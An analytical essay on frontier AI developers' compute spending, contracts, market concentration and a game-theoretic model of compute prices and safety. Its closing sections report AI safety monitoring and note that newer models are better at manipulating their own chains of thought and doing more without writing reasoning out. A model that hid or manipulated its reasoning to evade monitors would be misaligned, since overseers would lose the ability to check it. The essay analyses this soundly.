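In July 2026 Dwarkesh wrote that inference had grown from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to around half or more at leading developers. He thought these developers would have preferred to avoid the shift. A developer that uses most of its compute for inference is behaving as if better models were no longer worth the investment.

Patel believes developers are already moving compute toward R&D. He estimates that roughly 50% goes to research, 10% to training the models they release and 40% to inference, and he expects the inference share to shrink. As serving customers becomes more profitable, developers can pay for more research while using fewer megawatts for serving. He also thinks the fastest and best models create more value inside the company than outside customers would pay for them.

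Anthropic's accounts, which came out after Dwarkesh's essay, allow a test. These shares follow from Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| Share of Anthropic's compute bill | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Free access, at most | 5% | 7% |
| All serving, at most | 49% | 34% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |

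For Anthropic, these figures support Patel. They give only the maximum share that went to serving, so the actual share could have risen while the maximum fell. But that would require nearly a third of the apparent serving spending in early 2025 to have gone to something other than compute, even if all of it went to compute in 2026. The shares are also of spending, so if research ran on more expensive chips, its share of computing capacity was smaller than its share of spending.

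Anthropic counts Claude's work for its own staff as R&D although it is inference, which complicates the comparison. For all inference to reach half the bill in the first half of 2026, internal use would have had to cost about $1.5 billion, a quarter of the R&D figure. Divided among the roughly 5,300 staff Zvi gives for September, over 125 working days, that is more than $2,200 per person per day. At OpenAI, even in mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. Averages can be far above medians, but half still looks too high for inference's share of Anthropic's bill.

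The answer also depends on what counts as inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at each task, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers. Patel expects most compute to go to this kind of work. If Dwarkesh's figure included it, the two could disagree much less than they appear to.

Patel also makes a weaker argument. Anthropic was adding more compute each month while its revenue growth had stopped accelerating, so he concludes that a larger share of the new compute must have gone to R&D. Revenue per additional dollar of compute fell from $3.15 in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.25 in the third, but price cuts and expensive short-term capacity contributed to the decline. Adding back the $600 million lost to price cuts and removing the premium on short-term compute raises the third-quarter figure to about $2.30 if short-term compute cost 50%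 more than long-term capacity. If it cost twice as much, the figure rises to about $3.30 and the decline disappears.

The first-half figures are better evidence of what Anthropic wanted. Its spending on R&D compute grew about fivefold in a year while it was turning customers away. It could have used some of those chips to serve customers, so it presumably valued the research at least as highly as the revenue it was losing. Some chips may have been hard to switch from research to serving customers, though, and Anthropic had bought much of the capacity before it knew how fast demand would grow.

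Canceling final training runs wouldn't have freed many chips for customers, who compete mainly with experiments for compute in a shortage. Patel says the initial training of Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That averages at most 33 megawatts over a full year, and its developer began 2026 with somewhat less than 2,000.

No comparable split is available for OpenAI in 2026, so Dwarkesh could still be right about that company, which has far more consumers to serve. His 2024 figure also came from OpenAI, so Anthropic's accounts can't show whether OpenAI's share has risen since.

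Forecasting the split requires comparing how quickly the two uses are becoming more valuable. In the 100-megawatt example, if better models raise the value of a serving megawatt from $40 million to $60 million and the value of research doesn't change, research's best share falls from 60% to 40%. If every megawatt of research also becomes worth $20 million more, research's best share stays at 60%, and if it becomes worth $40 million more, that share rises to 80%. Patel's prediction therefore requires research to gain value faster than serving does. This could happen if AI systems make each experiment more productive, but higher revenue per megawatt alone would reduce research's share.

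### Would public shareholders change the split?

Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares to the public, so outside investors can see how much of its compute goes to research. Dwarkesh asked Patel about a hypothetical developer that has 20 gigawatts and wants to raise the share used for training from 60% to 70%. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, moving those 2 gigawatts to training would give up $200 billion a year. Patel answered that the executives and boards of Anthropic and OpenAI would still choose to build more capable AI, because they expect it to be far more profitable than current products.

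If Anthropic has 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, using a tenth of that capacity for research instead of customers could forgo up to $25 billion a year in revenue, at $50 million per megawatt. That is more than a third of its annualized third-quarter revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic had to lower its prices to sell the extra capacity.

Public shareholders would have little power to change how Anthropic divides its compute. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Zvi notes that the filing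 presents AI systems that improve AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without them. Investors can therefore expect much of the compute to go to research.

Microsoft's example is some evidence that ordinary public companies can make the same choice. It kept GPUs for its own products and research even though Azure's growth disappointed investors. But Microsoft could pay for this from a large, profitable software business, and the Copilot products that got GPUs first were already earning money.

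Shareholders will have more influence if Anthropic needs to raise more money. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's compute and other commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can cover the first year even if revenue is disappointing. Through 2030, the commitments average about $105 billion a year, well above its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would have to move chips from research to customers or persuade investors to pay for the research.

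## Choosing contracts, and who gains when compute becomes dearer

Anthropic could have avoided most of those commitments by renting compute for a few months at a time, but it would then have risked running short of chips or paying far more for them. Other choices, such as buying chips or hedging the price, also carry risks.

### What each way of securing compute costs

| Way to secure compute | Rough yearly cost per megawatt | Main remaining risk |
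|---|---|---|
| Short lease | $25–50 million in recent large deals | Losing the capacity, or paying more to keep it |
| Multi-year contract | $13–16 million | Paying for compute the developer no longer needs |
| Buying chips | About $14 million over five years | Low resale value |
| Self-designed chips | Less, after a large design cost | A late or disappointing design |
| Renting short-term and buying futures | The price fixed in the futures | Being unable to find chips |

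The multi-year figures come from two sets of contracts. OpenAI's deal with the cloud company Oracle covers up to 4.5 gigawatts for about $300 billion over roughly five years, according to *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026), an article on a German investor site. That is about $13 million per megawatt a year. 22V Research (2026) puts recent contracts with the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, at about $16 million per megawatt a year.

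Google pays SpaceX $48 million per megawatt a year. A short lease at that price costs less in total than a five-year contract at $16 million a year only if the developer needs the compute for less than 20 months. If the developer could sublet unwanted capacity for $8 million a year, the break-even point would fall to 12 months. Anthropic expects to need more compute for years, so flexibility alone doesn't explain why it rents so much from SpaceX. SpaceX also had finished data centers when most sellers were still building theirs.

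Buying can be slightly cheaper than a multi-year contract. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel puts the servers and networking for a gigawatt at $40–50 billion. At the midpoint, $45 million per megawatt, depreciation over five years is $9 million a year, and interest at 9% on an average debt of half the price adds $2 million. A building with a power connection adds about $2 million, on 22V Research's estimate, and electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $0.7 million. Buying adds little risk during those five years, because a tenant on a five-year contract also has to keep paying as the chips age. After that, the owner gains or loses depending on what the chips are still worth.

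Raising the money is the harder problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own sites, then found that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease. OpenAI settled for controlling the design of the hardware inside.

Anthropic also uses a middle course, which it calls Anthropic Direct. Other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation, while Anthropic leases the chips. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the gap between 72.5% of the remaining debt and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data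 center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The lenders wanted this guarantee partly because fewer companies can use Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, than Nvidia's chips.

Designing a chip makes sense only for a very large user. If a design costs $1 billion and saves $3 million a year per megawatt, a developer with 1,000 megawatts recovers the cost in four months. A developer with 20 megawatts would need almost 17 years, and the chip would be obsolete long before then.

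### Hedging the price

A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price in advance without arranging delivery. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s by the hour for a year and buys futures for the same number of hours at $2.75 an hour. If the price index averages $4 over the year, the futures pay the developer about $110 million. If it averages $2, the developer pays out about $66 million. Either way, its net cost is $2.75 an hour, provided its own rent matches the index.

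That condition often fails. Ornn's H100 index, for example, fell in early 2026 while contract prices were rising. A developer that had hedged a contract renewal with futures tied to that index would have lost money on the futures and paid more for its chips. Futures also pay only in cash, which doesn't help much when no chips are available to rent.

A contract can instead guarantee the chips and let the price follow an index, as many oil contracts do. BCG expects such contracts to develop for compute, but sellers have so far preferred fixed rates, and the indexes differ too much for everyone to trust the same one. A buyer who combined an indexed contract with futures on the same index would secure both the chips and the price. For now, a frontier developer with a compute bill of $10 billion a quarter probably can't hedge much of it this way.

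### A five-year commitment at a fixed price

Suppose a developer commits to 100 megawatts of compute for five years at $14 million per megawatt per year, or $1.4 billion a year. Its annual revenue is $2.5 billion and its other costs are $0.7 billion, which leaves a profit of $0.4 billion a year. At the start of the second year, the market price of compute either doubles or halves.

Compared with renting at the market price, the developer saves $5.6 billion over the remaining four years if the price doubles, and overpays by $2.8 billion if it halves. The developer's revenue is likely to move in the same direction as the market price, because a doubling probably means that demand for AI is strong, and a halving that it is weak.

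| Yearly result | Price unchanged | Price doubles | Price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.5 billion | $3.7 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Profit with the five-year contract | $0.4 billion | $1.6 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Profit renting at the market price | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Profit with half of each | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | −$0.25 billion |

In this example the fixed price makes profits less predictable. Fixing the cost of compute can turn a bad year for AI into one that ruins the developer. But the contract protects a developer if prices rise for a reason that brings it no extra revenue, such as a factory fire or a rival's success. It also guarantees the chips, while a developer that rents at the market price might find none available in the year it most wants them.

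If the price halves, the committed developer should still use its chips, because using them brings in $0.8 billion after other costs and subletting them would bring in $0.7 billion.

### Anthropic waited and OpenAI didn't

OpenAI made much larger plans than Anthropic at first. In December 2025, GMX reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to future infrastructure, while Anthropic had recently announced a $50 billion program. A few weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company was cautious because data centers take one to two years to build, so a developer has to guess its revenue that far ahead. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of compute a year and growth arrived one year late, "then you go bankrupt".

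Demand then grew much faster than Anthropic had planned for. In an earlier interview, Patel argued that this caution had left Anthropic worse placed than OpenAI. Part of the cost appears in the third-quarter accounts, where short-term compute probably added $1.7–2.5 billion to Anthropic's expenses, equal to 10–15% of its revenue. Anthropic also lost sales to customers it couldn't serve. A company can survive losses of this size, but it might not have survived committing to ten times too much compute.

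By autumn Anthropic had changed course. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, Tom's Hardware reports. Leases and later deals brought the total to $895.4 billion by November, about half of it due between 2031 and 2045. The National Law Review notes that this total excludes $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts.

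| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | For a serious breach or undelivered capacity |

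Anthropic has to pay the minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft even if it doesn't use the compute. The expensive SpaceX capacity is the easiest to give up, so Anthropic's average cost per megawatt would fall if demand weakened. But SpaceX can cancel too, which could leave Anthropic short if demand stayed strong.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine because the published totals measure different things. The $1.4 trillion figure covered broad plans. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion through 2030, while a July presentation listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Signed contracts come to about $730 billion, though many of the contract values are upper limits. Exame's *Projeto Stargate, de Trump e big techs, perde força* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave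 up an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and capacity in Norway, both of which Microsoft took over.

Committing early got OpenAI a good price. At 4.5 gigawatts, the Oracle contract costs about $12 billion a year less than it would at the newer deals' price of $16 million per megawatt. But OpenAI benefits only if it can use the compute or pass it on to someone else. Clubic's *Accueil mitigé de GPT-6.2* puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged since September and about 20% below its target, and its compute commitments at about $750 billion through 2030. Spread evenly over five years, those commitments come to about $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI can cover the gap for a while because it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

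So Anthropic bought too little compute for 2026, and OpenAI may have bought too much for the years after. A developer unsure of its growth would do better to sign long contracts only for the compute it would need in a year of slow growth, and to pay more for flexible capacity beyond that.

### Who can outbid whom

As in the earlier example, suppose developer A earns $50 million a year from each megawatt and can pay up to $40 million for one more. Developer B earns $20 million and, after $5 million in other costs, can pay up to $15 million. At a market price of $13 million, both buy. If the price rises to $18 million, B has to stop buying or find investors to cover its losses, while A still makes $22 million on the additional megawatt. To recover the extra $5 million, A would have to raise its token prices by 10% and B by 25%. The price rise also hurts A, unless B's customers switch to A or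 A can raise its prices.

Patel expects Anthropic and OpenAI to keep outbidding everyone else for this reason. OpenAI's recent results weaken the argument. If it has just over 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026, as Patel estimates, $50 billion of revenue is less than $10 million per megawatt of total compute, below the $10–15 million a megawatt typically costs. Much of the compute goes to research, so serving may still be very profitable, but OpenAI needs investors' money to keep buying at this rate. The equivalent figure for Anthropic, based on Sacra's estimate of $80 billion in annualized revenue, is at most about $16 million.

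### Does expensive compute favor the best model?

In the earlier example of the Alchian–Allen effect, when the price of chip time tripled, the leading model went from costing about four times as much as the open model to about twice as much. Dwarkesh adds that expensive compute could also help the leader because a better model may need less computation to finish a task.

Suppose a leading model finishes a task in 0.2 hours on an H100, and its developer adds $3 to the compute cost. A weaker model takes an hour because of its mistakes, but its host adds only 20 cents.

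| H100 price per hour | Task on the leading model | Task on the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3.40 | $2.20 |
| $4 | $3.80 | $4.20 |
| $20 | $7.00 | $20.20 |

The leading model becomes the cheaper choice once an H100 costs more than $3.50 an hour. At $20 an hour, its developer could add up to $16.20 per task before customers had a reason to switch, compared with $1.80 at $2 an hour.

The best model isn't always the most efficient, though. The leading developers gain most on hard tasks, where weaker models fail repeatedly, and may lose customers on easy ones, where a small open model needs less computation. Some uses would disappear. For instance, Dwarkesh expects high prices to rule out AI-generated short videos.

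### Using chips or renting them out

A company with more compute than it needs gains from a price rise whether or not its own models succeed. Suppose SpaceX earned $15 million per megawatt from its Grok models. If the rental price were $13 million per megawatt, it would keep its chips for Grok. If the price were $40 million, it would earn $25 million more per megawatt by renting them out. Patel sees SpaceX and Meta as the only plausible challengers to the two leaders because both can build data centers before finding a customer, then decide later whether to train their own models or rent to a rival.

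Renting compute to a rival can cost more than the rent brings in. Every megawatt SpaceX rents to Anthropic helps Anthropic improve Claude and win customers from Grok. If, for example, renting out a megawatt earns SpaceX an extra $25 million this year but reduces the future value of its own AI business by $30 million, SpaceX should keep the megawatt. The 90-day notice period lets SpaceX reconsider if Grok improves.

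Anthropic is exposed to similar decisions by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that suppliers could limit, reprice or end its access. Its long contracts reduce this risk until they expire.

### Startups in the queue

Startups have little chance of getting new capacity when larger buyers reserve it first. BCG reports that only 1% of data-center space is vacant and that customers have committed to about 92% of new capacity before it is built. On-demand chips had sold out by February 2026, so a startup that needed them had to wait or sign a longer contract.

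Longer minimum terms can be a bigger obstacle than higher hourly prices. Suppose a startup needs 256 H100s for three months. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about $1.5 million. A one-year minimum at $2.40 raises the bill to $5.4 million, and a three-year minimum at the same rate raises it to $16 million. With the three-year contract, the startup pays less per hour but has to commit more than ten times as much money, perhaps before it has a product to sell.

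Sellers can insist on long contracts during a shortage, as they did in 2023, and they want them because signed contracts help them borrow. Renewals of H100 contracts into 2028 keep even these older chips unavailable to newcomers.

Some reserved chips are mostly idle. According to a figure from the software company Cast.AI, cited by BCG, some businesses use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they rent or own. Buyers with spare capacity can often resell it only to the original seller. An open resale market would shorten the queue for GPUs without adding chips, and a few marketplaces, such as SF Compute, already offer resale.

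### How concentrated is compute?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Patel forecasts that the two companies will take 40–50% of new compute in 2027. Epoch AI's figures are shares of all existing compute, while Patel's is a share of the compute added in one year. It is therefore a mistake to conclude from them, as people sometimes do, that the companies' share is about to more than double.

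An analyst can combine these figures by adding each year's new capacity to the existing total. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. The table adds Patel's forecasts of 30 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026, about 30% of it for the two companies, and 50 gigawatts in 2027, 45% of it for them. Total capacity at the end of 2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation comes to roughly 18 gigawatts, while Patel's forecast for 2028 implies about 50.

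| End of year | OpenAI and Anthropic | Share if the world had 18 gigawatts in 2025 | Share if it had 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 gigawatts | 18% | 7% |
| 2026 | 12.3 gigawatts | 26% | 15% |
| 2027 | 34.8 gigawatts | 36% | 27% |

So even if Patel is right about 2027, the two companies would have about a quarter to a third of the world's AI power capacity at the end of that year. Their share of computing power would be higher, because more of their chips would be new. Patel expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028, but thinks this would require much higher bids. In Epoch AI's slower illustration, the leaders' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

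Contract totals make the market look more concentrated than it is. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed deals, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Meta own and use themselves. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### What could keep compute and AI from concentrating

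Patel says that most leading Chinese developers have only 100–200 megawatts of compute, a fiftieth to a twenty-fifth of what Anthropic should have at the end of 2026, yet their public models aren't far behind. Many of these developers release their models openly, so any cloud company can sell access to them without paying for the research.

Copying is one reason they need less, since training a model on a leading model's answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting contained 2,000 tokens of output, priced at $25 per million tokens, the collection would have cost $800,000. Anthropic is trying to limit the practice, though it also earns revenue from it, as Asianet Newsable notes. A leader could stop most copying by keeping its best models for internal use, but it would lose the revenue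 that lets it outbid others.

New supply would weaken the leaders' advantage by making compute cheap enough for companies that earn less from it. Much of the extra factory output should arrive in 2028. Government support could add to it, especially in China, where Patel says chipmakers receive more subsidies than those in the rest of the world combined. China now gets less than 10% of new AI compute, but Patel thinks it could add 50 gigawatts in 2029. Because its chips are less efficient, that might do only as much work as 20 gigawatts of American chips. It would also come too late to affect the race for compute in 2027.

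Lenders also limit how much compute the leaders can buy. Zvi notes that Anthropic's debt is rated just below investment grade, and both leaders need other companies to finance much of their expansion. If investors lose confidence, the leaders could be outbid for compute within months.

### Cheaper compute helps newcomers and leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper compute or more efficient use of it. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model than before. New abilities therefore tend to appear first at the largest developers and spread to others later.

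The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the earlier example cost about $190 million on H100s. A developer with $100 million can't afford it, while one with $10 billion can afford a run about 50 times as large. If the price of compute halves, the smaller developer can afford the original run, and the larger one can afford a run about 100 times as large. The larger developer can buy 100 times as much compute as the smaller one at either price.

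A price rise has the opposite effect. If the price doubles, the original run costs $380 million, and the smaller developer may have to wait about eight months longer for better algorithms to make it affordable. The leader's progress slows too, and it still has 100 times as much compute as the smaller developer if both pay the new price. But if half of the leader's budget is in contracts at the old price, it has 150 times as much.

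## Working out whether dearer compute makes AI safer

Higher compute prices slow the development of more capable models, but they also reduce safety research and monitoring. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly AI gets harder to make safe as it becomes more capable.

### A race between developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe rival developers that buy compute at a price r and divide it between performance and safety. Performance, p, gives a developer a better chance of winning the race to build a new AI system. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean nine chances to one, or a probability of 90%. The formulas are

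p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ),

where Xp and Xs are the compute for performance and for safety, and B and A measure how productively the developer uses them. One percent more performance compute raises performance by β percent, and one percent more safety compute raises the odds by α percent. The exponent θ describes the safety tax. With the same safety compute, a system with one percent more performance has odds about θ percent lower. θ could be negative for a product such as a self-driving car, which performs well only if it is also safe.

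A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so one with a performance of 3 beats a rival with a performance of 1 three times out of four. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and every developer bears a cost d. Each developer's expected payoff is therefore

probability of winning without a disaster − d × probability of a disaster − r × (Xs + Xp).

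Jensen and colleagues model the risk of disaster in two ways. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so two developers that are each 90% safe have an 81% chance of avoiding one. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster. For both, they used a computer to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own.

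### When a price rise improves safety

Putting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ).

If a price rise cuts both uses of compute to a fraction c of what they were, the odds change by a factor of c^(α−θβ). Since c is less than 1, the odds improve only if the exponent is negative, which means

θ > α/β.

Less safety compute lowers the odds, and less performance compute raises them. The condition is met when the second effect is stronger.

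One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses this condition. It states that higher prices improve safety when the odds respond more strongly to safety spending than to performance spending. The two elasticities are α and −θβ, so comparing their sizes gives the condition α > θβ. The equation shows that cutting both uses then lowers the odds. The abstract, the first of the paper's numbered claims and Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, all give the condition correctly.

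For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Two developers each start with odds of 9 and then cut both uses of compute to a quarter.

| | θ = 1.5 | θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, α − θβ | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| New odds | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Probability that one developer is safe (before: 90%) | 92.7% | 86.4% |
| Probability that both are safe (before: 81%) | 86% | 75% |

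Real developers would also change how they divide their compute. For two identical developers that can each cause a disaster, setting the benefit of the last unit of each kind of compute equal to its price gives

r × Xs = α × N × (½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)

r × Xp = β × N × [¼ − θ × (½ + d) ÷ (1 + s)],

where N is the probability that neither causes a disaster. The term ½ + d is what a disaster would cost a developer, namely its even chance of the prize plus d. Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the split between safety and performance depends on the price only through s. When the odds improve, developers move compute toward performance, and when the odds worsen, they move it toward safety.

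This makes the effect smaller but doesn't reverse it. If d is 0.5 and the price quadruples, total compute falls to about a quarter of its original level whether θ is 1.5 or 0.5. Each developer's probability of being safe rises from 90% to 91.2% if θ is 1.5, and falls from 90% to 87.6% if θ is 0.5.

Realistic price changes would matter even less. One-year rental prices for the H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If developers had cut their compute in proportion and kept the same split, a 90% chance of safety would have risen to 90.7% with the higher θ and fallen to 89.2% with the lower one.

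Better algorithms probably outweighed higher rents in 2026, so in the model it would count as a year of cheaper compute. If the algorithms improve performance but not safety research, B rises while A stays the same. With θ at 1.5, a 50% increase in B would cut the odds of safety from 9 to 4.9 for the same compute, which lowers the probability from 90% to 83%.

### Who should get a subsidy?

A government or a cloud company could also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues found that this can help a great deal or make matters worse, depending mainly on how large the discount is and who gets it.

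A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Suppose α and β are 0.5, θ is 1.5 and one developer's compute becomes almost free. It could double its performance, which divides its odds of avoiding a disaster by 2.8, and use 100 times as much compute for safety, which multiplies them by 10. Odds of 9 to 1 (a 90% probability) would rise to about 32 to 1 (97%). Its rival could no longer compete, so the subsidized developer would have little reason to increase performance further.

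A modest discount can have the opposite effect. If the price halves and the developer doubles both uses of compute, then with the same exponents its odds fall from 9 to 7.6, a probability of 88%. In the simulations, unless θ was low, safety fell as one developer's price dropped below its rival's and recovered only when the discount became very large.

Whether a compute discount does more for safety when it goes to the leader or the laggard depends on θ. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and offered one of them compute at half price. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but a discount for the leader puts the laggard further behind, and the laggard cuts safety to keep up. When θ is high, competition already leads both to underinvest in safety, and a discount for the leader somewhat reduces the pressure on the developer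 most likely to win. At the highest values of θ, giving no discount was better than giving one to either developer.

Subsidizing the more cautious developer can lead a reckless rival to cut corners on safety to keep up. This is true whether the developer is cautious because it thinks safety is difficult to achieve (a low A) or because it expects a disaster to harm it more (a high d). If the reckless developer gets the discount instead, it faces less pressure, and the cautious one doesn't cut safety as much in response.

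| Discount | Any developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| Very large, for one developer | Safety approaches 100% | Safety approaches 100% |
| Modest, for the leader instead of the laggard | Better if θ is high, worse if it is low | Better if θ is above −1 |
| Modest, for a developer that thinks safety is difficult | No general rule | Better if its rival thinks safety is very easy |
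| Modest, for a developer that fears disaster more | Worse if θ is low, otherwise unclear | Mostly the same, with some exceptions near θ = 0 |

So a policymaker needs to know which developers could cause a disaster before deciding who gets a subsidy. If a developer that is losing the race can still release something dangerous, its response to the subsidy matters as much as the leader's.

### What the model leaves out

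The model's only input is compute, which Jensen and colleagues chose partly because developers can change their compute faster than their staff. But safety research may need more people per chip than capability research does. Suppose compute makes up 50% of the cost of a safety project and 80% of the cost of a capability project, with staff making up the rest. Doubling the price of compute would then raise the cost of the safety project by 50% and the cost of the capability project by 80%, so a price rise would favor safety more than the model predicts.

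The prize is also fixed, so a developer gains nothing from better performance except a better chance of winning. In practice, better models earn more. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic links customer use, and therefore revenue, to new models, and considers continuous releases necessary for staying at the frontier. A developer in that position might use a very large subsidy to build something more powerful instead of something safer. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result on very large subsidies may not hold in that case.

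In the model, no developer can enter or leave the race. In practice, a large price rise would probably force out some weaker developers, leaving compute more concentrated. If ten developers could each cause a disaster, and each independently has a 99% chance of not doing so, the chance of avoiding one is about 90%. With five developers, it is about 95%. Low prices, by contrast, let in newcomers, some of which may do very little safety work.

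Jensen and colleagues also didn't prove most of their claims. They solved the model for a limited number of parameter values, mostly ones that seemed realistic, and accepted a claim if it held at every one. The result on prices is the most secure because the scaling argument also supports it. The claims about modest subsidies rest on the simulations and on informal explanations of why developers respond as they do. Someone planning a real subsidy should rerun the model with values suited to the case.

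### Is safety getting harder faster than compute can help?

Nobody has measured α, β and θ for frontier AI, but the condition is easier to test when stated as shares of compute. To keep the odds constant as performance compute grows tenfold, safety compute must grow by a factor of 10^(θβ/α). In the example above, that is about 32-fold if θ is 1.5 and about threefold if θ is 0.5. So higher prices help if safety needs a growing share of compute as models improve, and hurt if that share shrinks.

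There is some evidence that monitoring is taking a growing share of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes the company made after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model could be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had mainly monitored its internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it began monitoring every use with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more compute.

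This monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. If that percentage stayed the same and only the amount of inference grew, safety's share would be constant and θ would be exactly at the threshold. But OpenAI also had to monitor a larger part of its work as its models became more capable, which suggests a θ above the threshold. This evidence covers only one step at one company, and some of the new monitoring may have made up for too little monitoring in the past.

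Monitoring is expensive when chips are scarce. Monitoring 100 megawatts of inference takes about 20 megawatts of compute, which costs $260 million a year at a rent of $13 million per megawatt. If the developer could have earned $40 million from customers with each of those megawatts, monitoring costs it $800 million in lost revenue.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably behaves as people intend. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to monitor its models by reading their chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki also warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

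Safety and capability research also overlap more than the two formulas account for. Pachocki's examples are training on human feedback, which made early AI assistants both useful and better behaved, and chain-of-thought monitoring, which became possible only once models could reason in words. Research like this lowers θ because it improves performance and also provides tools for safety, and higher compute prices would slow progress on both.

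### What automated researchers can do with more compute

The best recent evidence on α comes from AI agents that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents proposed training methods for small open models and tested each method by training a model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

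Scores rose for all ten problems as the agents tried more methods. The best methods also reduced the problems on a test the agents never saw, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For the seven problems where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because they could try again after each result and the 28 researchers could not.

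The experiments were cheap. Testing 150 methods, roughly the number tried for each best result, would take 75 hours on an H200, or about $490 at the November 2026 price of $6.53 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each adds $960. The total, before the cost of scoring the models, is about $1,450, close to the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues would pay one human researcher for eight hours. Doubling the price of compute would hardly deter anyone from this kind of work.

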